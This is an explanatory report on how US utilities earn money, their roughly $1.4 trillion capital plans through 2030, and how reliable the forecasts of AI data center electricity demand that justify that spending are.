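# Utility grid spending and nuclear restarts tied to forecast AI electricity demand in the United States

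## How do US power companies earn their money?

US power companies are building plants and power lines, signing long contracts and reopening closed nuclear reactors to supply the data centers where technology companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the demand they are building for has not yet arrived. Shareholder-owned utilities alone plan to spend at least $1.4 trillion on all purposes through 2030, according to PowerLines, a nonprofit concerned with utility bills, and most of them cite data centers or rising demand among their reasons. A company that has borrowed and built to meet forecast demand may come to need that demand to arrive. It would then have a motive to oppose anything that slowed AI, whether legal limits on developing the most advanced systems, a halt on new data centers or a fall in market demand for computing. The strength of that motive depends on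 how the company earns its money, and US power companies do so in several quite different ways.

### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) is a unit for the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer uses it. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity that one megawatt delivers in an hour. The average household served by a shareholder-owned utility used about 0.83 MWh a month in 2024, according to APPA's *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026), a digest of federal data from the trade association of government-owned utilities.

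McHale and Wiseman (2026), in *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers*, give the example of a data center that can draw 200 MW and on average draws half of that. In a year it uses 876,000 MWh (100 MW × 8,760 hours), more electricity than 80,000 households use.

Supply has to match demand at every moment, so power companies need enough megawatts of capacity for the busiest hour of the year. A household's bill, however, depends mostly on the energy it uses over the month. If a utility builds for a customer expected to need 200 MW and the customer needs only 50 MW, the utility has still paid for 200 MW of capacity.

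### Utilities, merchants and cooperatives

An investor-owned utility belongs to shareholders and holds a local monopoly on delivering electricity. A state commission sets the rates paid by its customers, who are called ratepayers. In return for the monopoly, the utility must by law supply any eligible customer in its territory, a duty known as the obligation to serve. The 174 investor-owned utilities in the US served 66.2% of the country's electricity customers in 2024, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA).

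A merchant generator, such as Vistra or LS Power, owns power plants and sells their output at market prices or by contract. No one is required to buy from it and no regulator sets its return, so it gains when prices rise and loses when they fall. Non-utility owners, most of them merchants, held about 606,000 MW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 438,000 MW for investor-owned utilities. Some parent companies own both kinds of business. NextEra, for example, owns Florida's largest utility and a large business that sells power by contract across the country.

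The remaining customers mostly buy from utilities without shareholders. Cities, states, special districts and the federal government run publicly owned utilities. APPA counts 1,998 of these, serving 15.0% of customers. The 859 cooperatives, which belong to the people they supply, serve 13.2%. EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, traces cooperatives to the 1930s in *Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017* (2019). Only a tenth of rural homes had electricity then, and farmers used loans under the Rural Electrification Act of 1936 to form their own suppliers. Neither kind of utility earns a profit for outside owners, which removes one motive to overbuild. But both borrow to build, and if a plant turns out to be a mistake, only the customers can repay the debt.

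### Who may own a power plant

For most of the twentieth century, a single company generated, transmitted and delivered the electricity in its area, a model called vertical integration. Much of the South and West still uses this model, according to EPA, the federal environmental regulator. There, the utility forecasts demand, builds or buys the supply, and recovers the cost through rates that the state commission approves. Because approved costs flow into rates, customers bear much of the long-term investment risk, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by a data center trade group.

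Starting in the 1990s, other states broke up the old arrangement, hoping that competition would lower prices. In these restructured states, the local utility generally keeps the wires, and independent companies own the plants and compete to sell the power. The number of restructured states depends on the definition. Kearney (2025), reporting for Reuters, classed about half of the states as deregulated, meaning that a utility that owns the wires generally cannot also own regulated plants. Hibbard (2023) used a narrower test and counted 17 states and the District of Columbia where at least some customers can choose their supplier. Shea (2017), in *Electricity and Natural Gas Restructuring*, observed that no two restructured states are exactly alike, with Texas perhaps the most open. Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, is a hybrid because its main utility, Dominion, owns regulated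 plants and also trades in a regional market.

In a restructured state, a plant earns most of its money in the energy market, where it sells electricity by the megawatt-hour. Generators offer their output at a price, and the regional grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The last offer it accepts sets the price for every accepted plant.

Some regions also have a capacity market, which pays power plants for committing to be available in a future year. The grid operator projects that year's highest demand and adds a reserve margin in case the forecast is wrong. Companies that supply customers must cover their share of the total, and an auction sets the price. At an illustrative price of $300 per megawatt per day, a plant that the operator credits with 1,000 MW would collect about $110 million over the year, even if it rarely ran. Its energy sales would be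 additional income.

The auction uses a demand projection, so a forecast of new data centers can raise the price before any of them opens. Owners of existing plants then earn more without building anything. Merchants therefore profit from AI demand when supply is tight, while utilities profit from it by building. Beer and colleagues describe the price pressure as often temporary, since high prices should attract new plants, but say that permits and connection queues can delay this response.

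Several wires-only utilities want to own plants again. Calvin Butler, the chief executive of Exelon, told Reuters in September 2025 that the company would push for the necessary state law changes in the 2026 legislative sessions. Inside Climate News' *Utilities Want to Regain the Ability to Build Power Plants in PJM* described utility-backed bills in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. (PJM runs the grid and the wholesale market in all or part of 13 states.) Such laws would hurt independent producers, who would face rivals that could pass their costs straight to customers. David Lapp, Maryland's consumer advocate, objected that ratepayers would keep paying for a plant for years even if nobody needed it, News From The States reported.

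### The revenue requirement

What exactly do the utilities want back? The answer lies in a formula that nearly every state commission uses in some version. The revenue requirement is the yearly sum that a utility may collect from its customers. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a training manual from the association of state utility regulators, gives it as

RR = r × RB + O&M + D + T

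RB is the rate base, the value of the utility's plants and wires minus past depreciation, and r is the allowed rate of return. O&M is the cost of operation and maintenance, D is depreciation (the part of the original cost that customers repay each year), and T is tax.

Suppose a utility builds a plant for $1 billion, expects it to last 40 years and has permission to earn a 7.5% return. In the first year the return is 7.5% of $1 billion, or $75 million, and depreciation is $1 billion divided by 40, or $25 million. Customers therefore owe $100 million for the plant that year, plus the cost of fuel, staff and taxes. In the second year the rate base falls to $975 million and the return to about $73 million, and both continue to fall each year.

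| Year | Rate base at start of year | Return at 7.5% | Depreciation | Total before fuel, operation and tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | $75.0 million | $25 million | $100.0 million |
| 11 | $750 million | $56.3 million | $25 million | $81.3 million |
| 21 | $500 million | $37.5 million | $25 million | $62.5 million |
| 31 | $250 million | $18.8 million | $25 million | $43.8 million |
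| 40 | $25 million | $1.9 million | $25 million | $26.9 million |

Over 40 years the return adds up to about $1.54 billion, on top of the $1 billion itself. Real accounts are more complicated, but the charge is still highest at the start and lasts for decades.

Only part of the return is profit. Utilities raise roughly half their money from lenders and half from shareholders, according to *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025). If lenders charge 5% and the commission allows shareholders 10%, the average is 7.5%, and the first year's $75 million return splits into $25 million of interest and $50 million for shareholders. Customers also pay the income tax on the shareholders' part.

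NARUC describes this return as "authorized (not guaranteed)", though news reports often call it guaranteed. If costs are higher or sales are lower than expected after the commission sets rates, the utility earns less than 7.5% until the commission sets new ones. Still, a merchant generator has no comparable authorized return.

### Why building pays better than buying

A utility earns a return on capital spending because that money stays tied up. Shareholders who put $500 million into a plant get it back over 40 years and could have invested it elsewhere in the meantime. Operating costs earn no return because customers repay them quickly. If the utility spends $25 million on fuel, it collects $25 million from customers, usually within a year or so. The same generally holds for electricity the utility buys from another company. A utility that needs to supply a new data center can therefore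 sign a contract with a merchant generator and earn nothing on it, or build its own plant and earn a return for decades.

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, worked out what this does to a company's choices. They modeled a monopoly that seeks the highest profit under a cap on its rate of return, and they had telephone and telegraph companies in mind. In modern notation, let r be what capital really costs the firm, s the return the regulator allows, and w the price of labor, standing in for everything that is not capital. A firm that minimizes its costs adds capital in place of labor until the ratio of their marginal products equals r/w. The firm under the cap stops at a different ratio:

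[r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)] / w

λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how tightly the cap constrains the firm. When s is larger than r, the expression is smaller than r/w, so the firm behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is. It therefore uses too much capital, and its output costs society more than it should. If s equals r, the extra term is zero and there is no bias.

How much a utility's owners gain from an investment therefore depends on the gap between the allowed return and the true cost of capital. In principle the two should be equal. Jamison, in a University of Florida primer, defines the allowed return as the cost that the utility incurs to finance its rate base. But nobody can observe the return that shareholders require, so commissions estimate it using financial models and judgment. If the $1 billion plant earns 7.5% and its capital costs 7%, the owners earn $5 million more than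 the cost of capital in the first year.

For decades the evidence that utilities respond to this incentive was thin. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis assembled the rate cases of all major US electricity and gas utilities over about 40 years and found allowed returns on equity one to five percentage points above what a standard model of investors' requirements implied. They also found that utilities delay their next rate case when their allowed return has become high and file sooner when it has become low. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026), in *Rate of return regulation revisited*, the published version of the work, report that one extra percentage point of return on equity is associated with 2% to 4% more capital, and that excess returns have cost consumers about $7 billion a year on average.

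That partly supports Averch and Johnson. Most of the $7 billion comes from overpaying for capital that utilities would have owned anyway. The working paper calls the distortion of investment "largely second order" for consumers, and in electricity it showed up more in local distribution networks than in power plants. Other factors discourage building, such as slow permits and utilities' fear that a regulator won't let them recover their costs. The return seems to encourage utilities to build, but not enough to cause a building boom by itself. A utility still has to show its commission that customers need the plant, and a forecast of very large new customers is about the best argument it could make.

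### From investor presentation to monthly bill

A project usually appears first in a utility's capital plan, which lays out several years of planned spending for investors. Regulators may not have approved this spending, and PowerLines cautions that the figures may differ from those the utility later gives its commission.

Next, in states that require it, the utility prepares a resource plan. The plan sets out the utility's demand forecast, fuel price assumptions and reliability targets, and proposes the cheapest mix of supply that would meet the demand and reliability targets over the long term. If the forecast includes data centers, the plan will include plants to serve them. State regulators also review individual proposals for new plants and local lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates long-distance transmission and wholesale sales.

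Commissions set a utility's revenue through a rate case, a proceeding much like a trial. The utility submits its costs for a test year, a 12-month period used to represent the years ahead. Commission staff and consumer advocates examine the figures, witnesses testify and face cross-examination, and the parties either settle or wait for a decision, which they can challenge in court. The allowed return is among the most disputed items. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that commissions often round it to whole numbers, although a fraction of a point can mean millions of dollars, and tend to approve lower returns in fully litigated cases than in settled ones. PowerLines reports that regulators approved 64% of the dollars utilities requested over the last five years, up from 52% over the previous 20.

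Regulators apply two tests to decide whether a plant's cost enters the rates. The spending must be prudent, meaning that a reasonable manager could have made the same decision with the information available at the time. The plant must also be used and useful, meaning that it is in service and customers benefit from it. A plant built on a sensible forecast can pass the first test even if the forecast later proves wrong. Whether it passes the second depends on how the plant is being used by then and how strictly the state applies the rule.

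Regulators can let utilities recover some costs sooner. A commission may put construction work in progress into the rate base, so that customers start paying before the plant runs. Otherwise the utility adds its financing costs during construction to the plant's value and collects them later, with a return. Paying early is risky for customers. In South Carolina, they paid for nuclear plants that their suppliers never completed, according to Resources for the Future's *US Electricity Markets 101*. Many utilities also have riders, which are surcharges that recover particular costs between rate cases. NARUC says riders make rate increases smoother and cost recovery faster, but warns that they can weaken the incentive to control costs.

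Last, the commission divides the revenue requirement among households, businesses and industry, so a smaller share for one group means a larger share for the others. Each group's rate is roughly its share divided by the electricity it buys. A large new customer can therefore lower everyone's rate by sharing the fixed costs, but building a plant for a customer who never comes can raise it. When an asset no longer earns enough to pay for itself, the cost its owner has not yet recovered is called a stranded cost.

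## How much do utilities plan to spend, and how much of it is for AI?

The $1.4 trillion figure comes from a review that PowerLines published in April 2026. PowerLines added up the capital plans of 51 investor-owned utilities for 2026 through 2030, using their earnings calls, investor presentations and annual reports for the last quarter of 2025. The plans of a year earlier, for 2025 through 2029, totaled $1.1 trillion.

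The headline total is approximate. The 51 plans in the review's appendix add up to about $1.36 trillion, slightly less than the headline figure, but 14 of them cover fewer than five years, and full five-year plans from those companies would raise the total. Rounding probably also explains why PowerLines puts the increase at 21% and Fortune's *US utility spending jumps to $1.4 trillion amid AI construction boom* (2026) puts it at 27%. The plans cover whole holding companies, so some of the money is for gas networks and corporate property.

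Ten companies account for $707 billion, more than half of the total, although they serve only about 44% of electricity customers.

| Company | Plan ($ billion) | Share for power plants | Share for wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 102.8 | 49% | 39% |
| NextEra | 94.2 | not itemized | not itemized |
| Southern | 81.2 | 27% | 25% |
| Pacific Gas & Electric | 73.5 | 4% | 79% |
| American Electric Power | 72.0 | 29% | 50% |
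| Sempra | 64.9 | not itemized | not itemized |
| Dominion | 64.7 | 40% | 45% |
| Xcel | 60.0 | 39% | 49% |
| Exelon | 50.5 | 0% | 93% |
| Entergy | 43.5 | 57% | 40% |

Exelon's spending plan covers 2025 through 2029, and Entergy's also ends in 2029. NextEra has proposed a $66.8 billion merger with Dominion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GEV, D, CMS, AEP And PWR To Report Earnings This Week* (2026), and the two companies' spending plans total about $159 billion.

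Utilities in the South plan to spend $572 billion, far more than those in the Midwest ($272 billion), the West ($225 billion) or the Northeast ($195 billion). These figures add up to less than the national total because some projects cross regional lines and five companies did not report spending in a way that can be split by region.

PowerLines also estimates that households could pay for nearly half of the spending, because they paid 47% of the country's electricity bill last year. That share of the new capital is about $660 billion, though PowerLines gives it as "over $0.7 trillion". The estimate assumes that commissions will divide the new costs as they divided the old ones. If commissions make data centers pay for the equipment built to serve them, households' share will be smaller. The estimate also excludes the return and taxes that customers pay on the capital over the following decades.

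The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of the investor-owned electric companies, projected in October 2025 that they would spend more than $1.1 trillion over five years. They had spent $765 billion in the five years through 2024, as Bloomberg's *AI-Power Boom to Drive $1.1 Trillion in US Utility Grid Spending* (2025) reported, and $1.3 trillion in the ten years before the projection, according to Power Magazine. By July 2026 the projection was $239 billion for the year and $1.4 trillion through 2030, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *America's Electric Grid Delivered Record-Breaking Output as Heat Dome Blanketed the Nation* (2026). Lehmann, Lowrey and Doerr (2026), analysts at S&P Global, counted $1.295 trillion in planned spending for 46 electric and gas companies. All three projections draw on what the companies tell investors, so their agreement shows that the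 totals were added up about right, but not that the companies will spend the money.

### Plans at the end of 2026

Several of the largest plans have grown since the spring. American Electric Power (AEP), which serves parts of 11 states from Virginia to Texas, has changed the most. In October 2025, AEP (2025) had a $72 billion spending plan and 28 GW of contracted load, meaning new demand covered by signed customer agreements. By July 2026, AEP (2026) reported $78 billion and 69 GW. In October 2026, AEP (2026) announced a plan of $100 billion and 84 GW. The new plan runs from 2027 through 2031, so part of the increase in spending comes from replacing 2026 with 2031, a more expensive year.

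For scale, AEP's peak demand in late 2025 was 37 GW. The company counts a project as contracted only if it has a fully executed electric service agreement or a letter of agreement. Howland (2026) reported in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that most of the latest jump came from a single customer, a 10.4 GW data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio.

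In one year, AEP's contracted load tripled while its spending plan rose by 39%. Much of the gap is due to where the load is. Early in 2026, when contracted load totaled 56 GW, Texas accounted for 36 GW and Ohio for 11 GW. Both are restructured states, where AEP's utilities own wires rather than regulated power plants. Chief financial officer Trevor Mihalik also told analysts that the plan includes only some of the transmission expansion AEP expects to build in Texas, according to T&D World's *AEP Leaders Bump Capex Plan to $100B* (2026).

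Duke, which builds its own plants in most of its territory, has kept its spending plan at $103 billion, with a possible $5 billion to $10 billion more for plants and transmission, according to Benzinga's *Duke Energy Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Duke Energy (2026) says it will add 16 GW of generating capacity by 2031. But Penrod (2026) notes in *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan* that Duke's pipeline of prospective large loads, at 15.4 GW, has barely changed since the first quarter. Deals may have stalled, or new prospects may have replaced the ones that signed. Management expects to turn the pipeline into formal agreements by mid-2027, according to finanzen.at's *Duke Energy* (2026), and the spending to serve those customers would be in addition to the $103 billion.

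Southern, the parent of Georgia Power and Alabama Power, has signed contracts for 21 GW of demand and has another 7 GW in late-stage talks. Its five-year spending plan could reach $100 billion, up from $81 billion in the spring, according to Benzinga's *Southern Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Data centers on Southern's system already used 59% more electricity in the third quarter than a year earlier, while total sales, adjusted for weather, rose 3.5%.

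Oncor, the largest wires company in Texas, has a $47.5 billion plan for 2026 through 2030. Sempra owns 80% of Oncor, so much of this spending is also in Sempra's plan in the table. Oncor (2026) expects the 2027–2031 version to be about 20% larger, or roughly $57 billion, and will settle the figure early in 2027. Data center developers have asked Oncor to connect 293 GW, almost nine times the highest demand its system has ever carried. The plan isn't based on all of that load being connected. It also leaves out the first group of large loads that the Texas grid operator is now studying together, because that study won't produce a final transmission plan until the fall of 2027.

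### The share for AI

None of the three tallies gives a dollar figure for the data center share of the $1.4 trillion, and neither do the company statements above. Any percentage for the whole industry would be a guess.

Utilities instead give reasons for their spending. In earnings calls, 32 of the 51 companies cited data centers and load growth, 28 cited storms and the need for a sturdier system, and 16 cited aging equipment. Many cited more than one reason. The data center and load growth category also covers all other sources of new demand, such as factories.

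The breakdown by type of equipment doesn't show how much of the spending is for AI either, because data centers need both power lines and power plants. The 29 companies that itemize their plans put 49% of the money into transmission and distribution, 30% into power plants and 21% into everything else. AEP's transmission plan is partly meant to connect data centers. Entergy, which is putting more than half of its money into plants, expects data centers to make up about 60% of the growth among its large industrial customers through 2029, according to Lehmann and colleagues. Some of its plant spending is presumably for the other customers.

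Some of the spending clearly has causes other than AI. Pacific Gas & Electric, whose equipment started a series of deadly wildfires in 2017 and 2018, has the fourth-largest plan and is putting only 4% of it into generation. Entergy's Louisiana subsidiary has filed a ten-year, $5 billion plan for storm resilience. Across the industry, 21% to 33% of investment in wires goes to resilience and hardening, such as burying lines and replacing wooden poles, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *Electric Companies Prepare Year-Round to Strengthen Grid for Severe Weather* (2026). If the 29 itemized plans put the same share of their wires spending into this work, it makes up 10% to 16% of their total.

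FirstEnergy, which owns power lines in six states, has come closest to separating AI-related spending from the rest. Chief financial officer Jon Taylor told analysts that each gigawatt of contracted demand leads to about $250 million of transmission investment, T&D World reported. The company has signed contracts for roughly 4 GW since January, which would mean about $1 billion of investment. It expects to raise its $19 billion transmission budget by at least a quarter, or $4.75 billion, and Taylor said most of the increase was for work on the existing system. The ratio doesn't apply to Duke or Entergy, which also have to build power plants and so spend far more per gigawatt.

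Utilities spent $765 billion from 2020 through 2024, and repeating that would account for more than half of the planned $1.4 trillion. The remaining $635 billion or so can't all be attributed to AI demand, because it also includes inflation and replacement work. Power transformers, for example, cost about 77% more in 2025 than in 2019, according to Wood Mackenzie data in National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

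The reasons companies give also depend on their audience. PowerLines notes that a utility may present a project to investors as growth and then defend it before its commission as a matter of reliability. The emphasis can also change with politics. *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 elections, in which electricity bills were a leading issue, executives who had been promoting their data center pipelines began to stress how varied their sources of growth were. Ted Geisler, who runs the parent company of Arizona Public Service, told investors that manufacturing accounted for more of its load growth than data centers did (T&D World, 2026). That may well be true, but the largest of those manufacturers is the chipmaker TSMC, and a fall in demand for AI would also affect its Phoenix factories.

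### From announcement to construction

A newly announced capital plan commits a company to little. Executives have told investors to expect Southern's $100 billion and Oncor's extra 20%, but either company could scale back its plan without anyone's approval. A single earnings call can therefore add billions of dollars to the national total of planned spending.

Utilities next apply for permission to build. In the first nine months of 2026, Oncor applied to build 16 transmission projects, and the Texas commission had approved eight of them by the end of September. It also approved five applications from earlier years. These approvals may not be final, and opponents have asked the commission to reconsider two high-voltage lines in West Texas that it approved in August. The rate case usually comes later, and a five-year plan can expire or change before the case begins.

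Once construction starts, cancellation becomes expensive. In April 2026, Entergy had nearly 9 GW of new capacity approved and under construction, about two-thirds of the 13 GW it plans through 2029. The last stage is money spent, and by the end of September Oncor had spent $6.3 billion of the $9.0 billion it planned for 2026.

Utilities order some equipment before their plants are approved. By July AEP had secured about 13 GW of gas turbines and was considering 10 GW more. Companies benefit from ordering early because equipment takes so long to arrive. In 2025 the average wait for a large power transformer was 128 weeks. But a company that has paid for turbines has a reason to want the plants approved.

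### Does planned spending happen?

Over the past ten years, utilities spent an average of about 95% of what they had projected for the year, according to PowerLines. That comparison uses the latest projection for each year, made when much of the work was already under way. It measures how well utilities predict the next several months of spending, so it is not a good guide to how much of the $1.4 trillion in their five-year plans they will spend.

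The most recent year fits the pattern. In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) projected that the companies would spend $214.7 billion that year, and they spent roughly $200 billion, or 93% of the projection. Forecasts made further ahead have lately been raised. In April 2025, the S&P Global (2025) projection for 2026 was $222 billion, and a year later it was $259 billion. The figures for later years are still forecasts, and the companies may not spend that much.

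A more basic reason to doubt that the 95% record will carry over is that utility spending now depends more on individual customers. Most of it used to consist of many small jobs, such as replacing poles or connecting new suburbs, so no single customer could change the total much. Now one data center accounts for about an eighth of AEP's contracted load. If a customer of that size withdraws before construction starts, the utility can cancel a large block of spending at once. Something similar has happened in PJM, where utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads. A special purchase of new power supply there may now be as small as 630 MW, down from an initial target of 6,800 MW, according to Utility Dive's *How voters could shape electricity policy* (2026).

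If the customer withdraws after the plant is built, the utility's spending will still match its plan, even though the plant may have no one to serve.

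## How reliable are the forecasts of AI electricity demand?

For about two decades, US electricity demand barely grew, and forecasters mostly projected it from its past statistical relationship to weather, population and the economy. That method fails for data centers, whose demand doesn't follow population or economic growth, and most utilities have served too few of them to have a record to learn from. Forecasters now start from a list of customers who have asked for power and estimate how many will end up using it.

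### From inquiry to forecast

*Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025), a report by ESIG, an association of grid engineers and planners, describes in detail how forecasters estimate demand from large electricity users. ESIG reviewed more than two dozen forecasts and heard from 17 organizations that make them.

A developer first files a connection request, which states how many megawatts the project needs and when. The utility then studies what lines and substations the project would require. If it needs major new transmission, the work can take five to ten years. The developer next signs a letter authorizing the utility to design and build the connection, and almost always commits money at this stage. The last document, the electric service agreement, sets the contract length, the minimum bill and the schedule on which demand will rise. Some utilities sign this agreement years ahead, so that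 the customer is responsible for any stranded costs. Others wait until the final year before service, when the customer has a better idea of what it needs. "Contracted" load can therefore mean different things at different utilities.

Dominion has found that cloud providers' new data centers take three to five years to reach full demand, and that buildings rented to several tenants take five to seven. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, assumes that a new data center's demand grows by 20% of its final peak each year. Many projects also open late, and in Texas the average delay was 218 days.

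The utility then has to decide how much of each request to count. Exelon's 2025 forecast counts only projects with financial and construction commitments. These came to 20 GW, which Exelon multiplied by 70% to get 14 GW. It left out another 45 GW of requests. Other utilities include some projects that have signed nothing, because power plants take so long to build that waiting for signatures could leave them short of capacity. Dominion has more than 11 years of data center records and a separate statistical model for each of its seven largest data center customers. Few other utilities have comparable records or models. Several forecasters told ESIG that they had little confidence in the figures data center customers supply, even in signed contracts.

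The final adjustment is for how much each customer adds to the coincident peak, which is the demand at the hour when the whole system is busiest. Cryptocurrency miners in Texas add little because they cut back sharply when wholesale prices spike, while cloud data centers run steadily and add nearly everything they draw.

Put together, a project's place in the forecast for a given year is roughly

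requested megawatts × chance that the project opens × share built by that year × peak draw as a share of built capacity × share of that draw at the system's peak hour

Suppose a customer has signed for 1,000 MW, so the chance that its site opens is close to 100%. If 70% of the site is built, the equipment peaks at 70% of its capacity and the site runs around the clock, it draws 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 490 MW. A utility that put the full 1,000 MW in its forecast would have planned for about twice what it needed.

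Duplicate requests cause a different error. A developer that wants one 1,000 MW site may apply to five utilities and build wherever it gets power soonest, so the five queues together include 5,000 MW of requests. If each utility gives the project a 50% chance, their forecasts add up to 2,500 MW. If each gives it 20%, the total is the correct 1,000 MW, but four utilities have each planned 200 MW for a project built elsewhere, and the fifth is 800 MW short. ESIG found that developers often file several applications, and that utilities seldom know about the others because customer data are confidential.

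ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, reviewed its own record and found that 55.4% of the large projects due in service in 2024 were running by February 2025. Data centers due between 2022 and 2024 were drawing 49.8% of the load they had requested. The final rates could be higher, since some of the late projects have presumably opened since then and some of the data centers may not yet have reached full use. It is also unclear whether these rates apply to the gigawatt-scale AI sites now waiting to connect, because no utility has a long record with sites that large.

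### The national totals

The usual national forecast is a sum of the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with federal regulators, compiled each year by the consulting firm Grid Strategies. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) puts five-year growth in summer peak demand at 166 GW, or 20%. The same exercise gave 24 GW in 2022, 38 GW in 2023 and 64 GW in 2024. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was smaller than these figures suggest, because the 64 GW leaves out updates that would have raised the 2024 total to 127 GW.

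About 90 GW of the 166 GW comes from data centers. Factories account for about 30 GW, and oil, gas and mining for 10 GW. Everything else, including electric vehicles and heating, accounts for another 30 GW. Texas alone expects 53 GW, which would raise its peak by 62% in five years.

Grid Strategies' web page *Load Growth Forecast Reports* still lists the 2025 edition as the latest, and in November 2026 Shipley Energy's *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US* also gave 166 GW as the utilities' most recent figure. NERC, which oversees grid reliability, has a newer total that covers a longer period. It expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW over ten years, almost 70% more than in its previous assessment, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026).

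*Data Centers Could Consume Up to 17% of U.S. Electricity by 2030* (2026), from the nonprofit energy research institute EPRI, bases its forecasts on how far along known projects are. The low scenario assumes that most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be fully running by 2030. Data centers would then use 9% of US generation, up from 4% to 5% now. The high scenario assumes that everything under construction or in advanced planning will be running, plus 30% of projects in early planning, which would bring the share to 17%. Virginia's data centers already use about a quarter of the state's electricity and would use 39% to 57% of it by 2030.

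Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecasts data center electricity demand by estimating how much computing equipment will be in use and how much cooling it will need. Its 2024 report projected that data centers would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity in 2028. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) still relied on that report in the summer of 2026, presenting it alongside EPRI's.

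The 90 GW of new data centers that utilities forecast would use about 650 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if they ran like Dominion's large data centers, which use 82% as much energy as they would if they ran at their peak all the time. One TWh is a million megawatt-hours. Existing data centers use a little over 200 TWh a year. Together, the new and existing data centers would take about 15% of the electricity that utilities expect to supply in 2030, which is toward the top of EPRI's range. For the utilities' forecast to be right, many projects that are still only planned would have to open within four years.

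### Signs of inflation

The connection queues are inflated. Oncor, a single Texas utility, has 293 GW of data center requests, while *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 100 GW of planned data center capacity in the whole state. It also cites a 2025 ERCOT forecast of 33 GW of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency sites by 2031. In August 2026, the governor ordered an audit of the projects in ERCOT's queue, with the report due in mid-December (Veluppillai and Painter, 2026, *This Year's Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*).

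An inflated queue matters little if the forecaster discounts it enough, and a good test of this is whether the forecast falls when applicants have to commit themselves. ESIG reports that an unnamed utility cut its large-load forecast significantly after regulators approved a tariff requiring projects to meet development milestones. PJM now leaves a project out of the first three years of its forecast unless the customer has a service obligation or a construction commitment. In January 2026, PJM lowered its forecast for the 2028 summer peak by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, partly because of this rule, according to POWER's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* (2026). Changes to its economic and electric vehicle assumptions also contributed. A few months earlier, Wilson and colleagues had noted that requests under review could add as much as 27 GW to PJM's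 forecast for 2030, but the new forecast was lower than the previous one for every year through at least 2032. PJM still raised its forecast growth rate for the decade from 3.1% to 3.6% a year.

Making customers pay doesn't remove real demand. Since 2025, AEP's Ohio utility has made new data centers pay for most of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not, and AEP still signed a 10.4 GW data center in the state in 2026. Making customers pay also doesn't remove every doubtful project. ESIG points out that many of these customers are so rich that a deposit costs them little. A company worth trillions of dollars may pay one to keep a site available in case it needs it.

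The utility profit model is one of the things complicating attempts to weed out speculative projects, according to interviewees in Martucci (2026), *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*. This is unsurprising, since utilities earn a return on what they build. Duke Energy's forecast for North Carolina illustrates the possible effect. In a December 2026 report, a state task force found that Duke projects significantly more demand than the projects that have taken steps to connect would account for, according to WSOC-TV's *Report questions Duke Energy’s forecast for North Carolina’s energy demand* (2026). Large users account for about 85% of the projected growth.

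National electricity consumption is also growing far more slowly than the utilities' five-year forecasts require. EIA expects the country to use 4,306 TWh in 2026 and 4,370 TWh in 2027, up from 4,216 TWh in 2025, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). Those are increases of 2.1% and 1.5%. The utilities' forecasts add up to about 5,590 TWh in 2030. To reach that from EIA's 2027 figure, consumption would have to grow by about 8.5% a year for three years, a pace the country last averaged in the 1950s. Some of that growth will probably come late, if it comes at all. Utilities overestimated demand in the 1970s, when they built large plants for industrial growth that then stalled, according to E3's *Large loads and data centers*.

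### Checks against chip supply

A data center without chips uses almost no power, so chip production limits AI electricity demand, and analysts can estimate that limit without relying on connection queues. They estimate how many AI chips manufacturers will ship, what share will go to the US, and how much power each will need, including servers and cooling. For example, ten million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each would draw up to 15 GW.

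In mid-2024 the investment bank TD Cowen used this approach to project 65 GW of new demand by 2030. Wilson and colleagues found that this figure and other analysts' estimates were well below the utilities' 90 GW, and concluded that the utilities had probably overstated data center growth by about 25 GW.

A newer projection contradicts that conclusion. BloombergNEF (BNEF), an energy research firm, now projects from chip supply that US data centers will need about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033, as Walton reported in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). These totals include existing data centers, which probably peak at around 28 GW if they run as steadily as Dominion's. BNEF's 2030 figure therefore implies roughly 90 GW of growth by then, the same as the sum of the utilities' forecasts, which an earlier chip-based check had seemed to refute.

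| Forecast | What the forecaster counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities, compiled by Wilson and colleagues | Requests and contracts, discounted by each utility | About 90 GW of new demand by 2030 |
| EPRI | Projects, by stage of development | 9% to 17% of generation in 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab | Computing equipment and cooling | 6.7% to 12% of consumption in 2028 |
| TD Cowen, 2024 | Chip shipments | 65 GW of new demand by 2030 |
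| BNEF, 2026 | Chip supply | 118 GW in total in 2030 |

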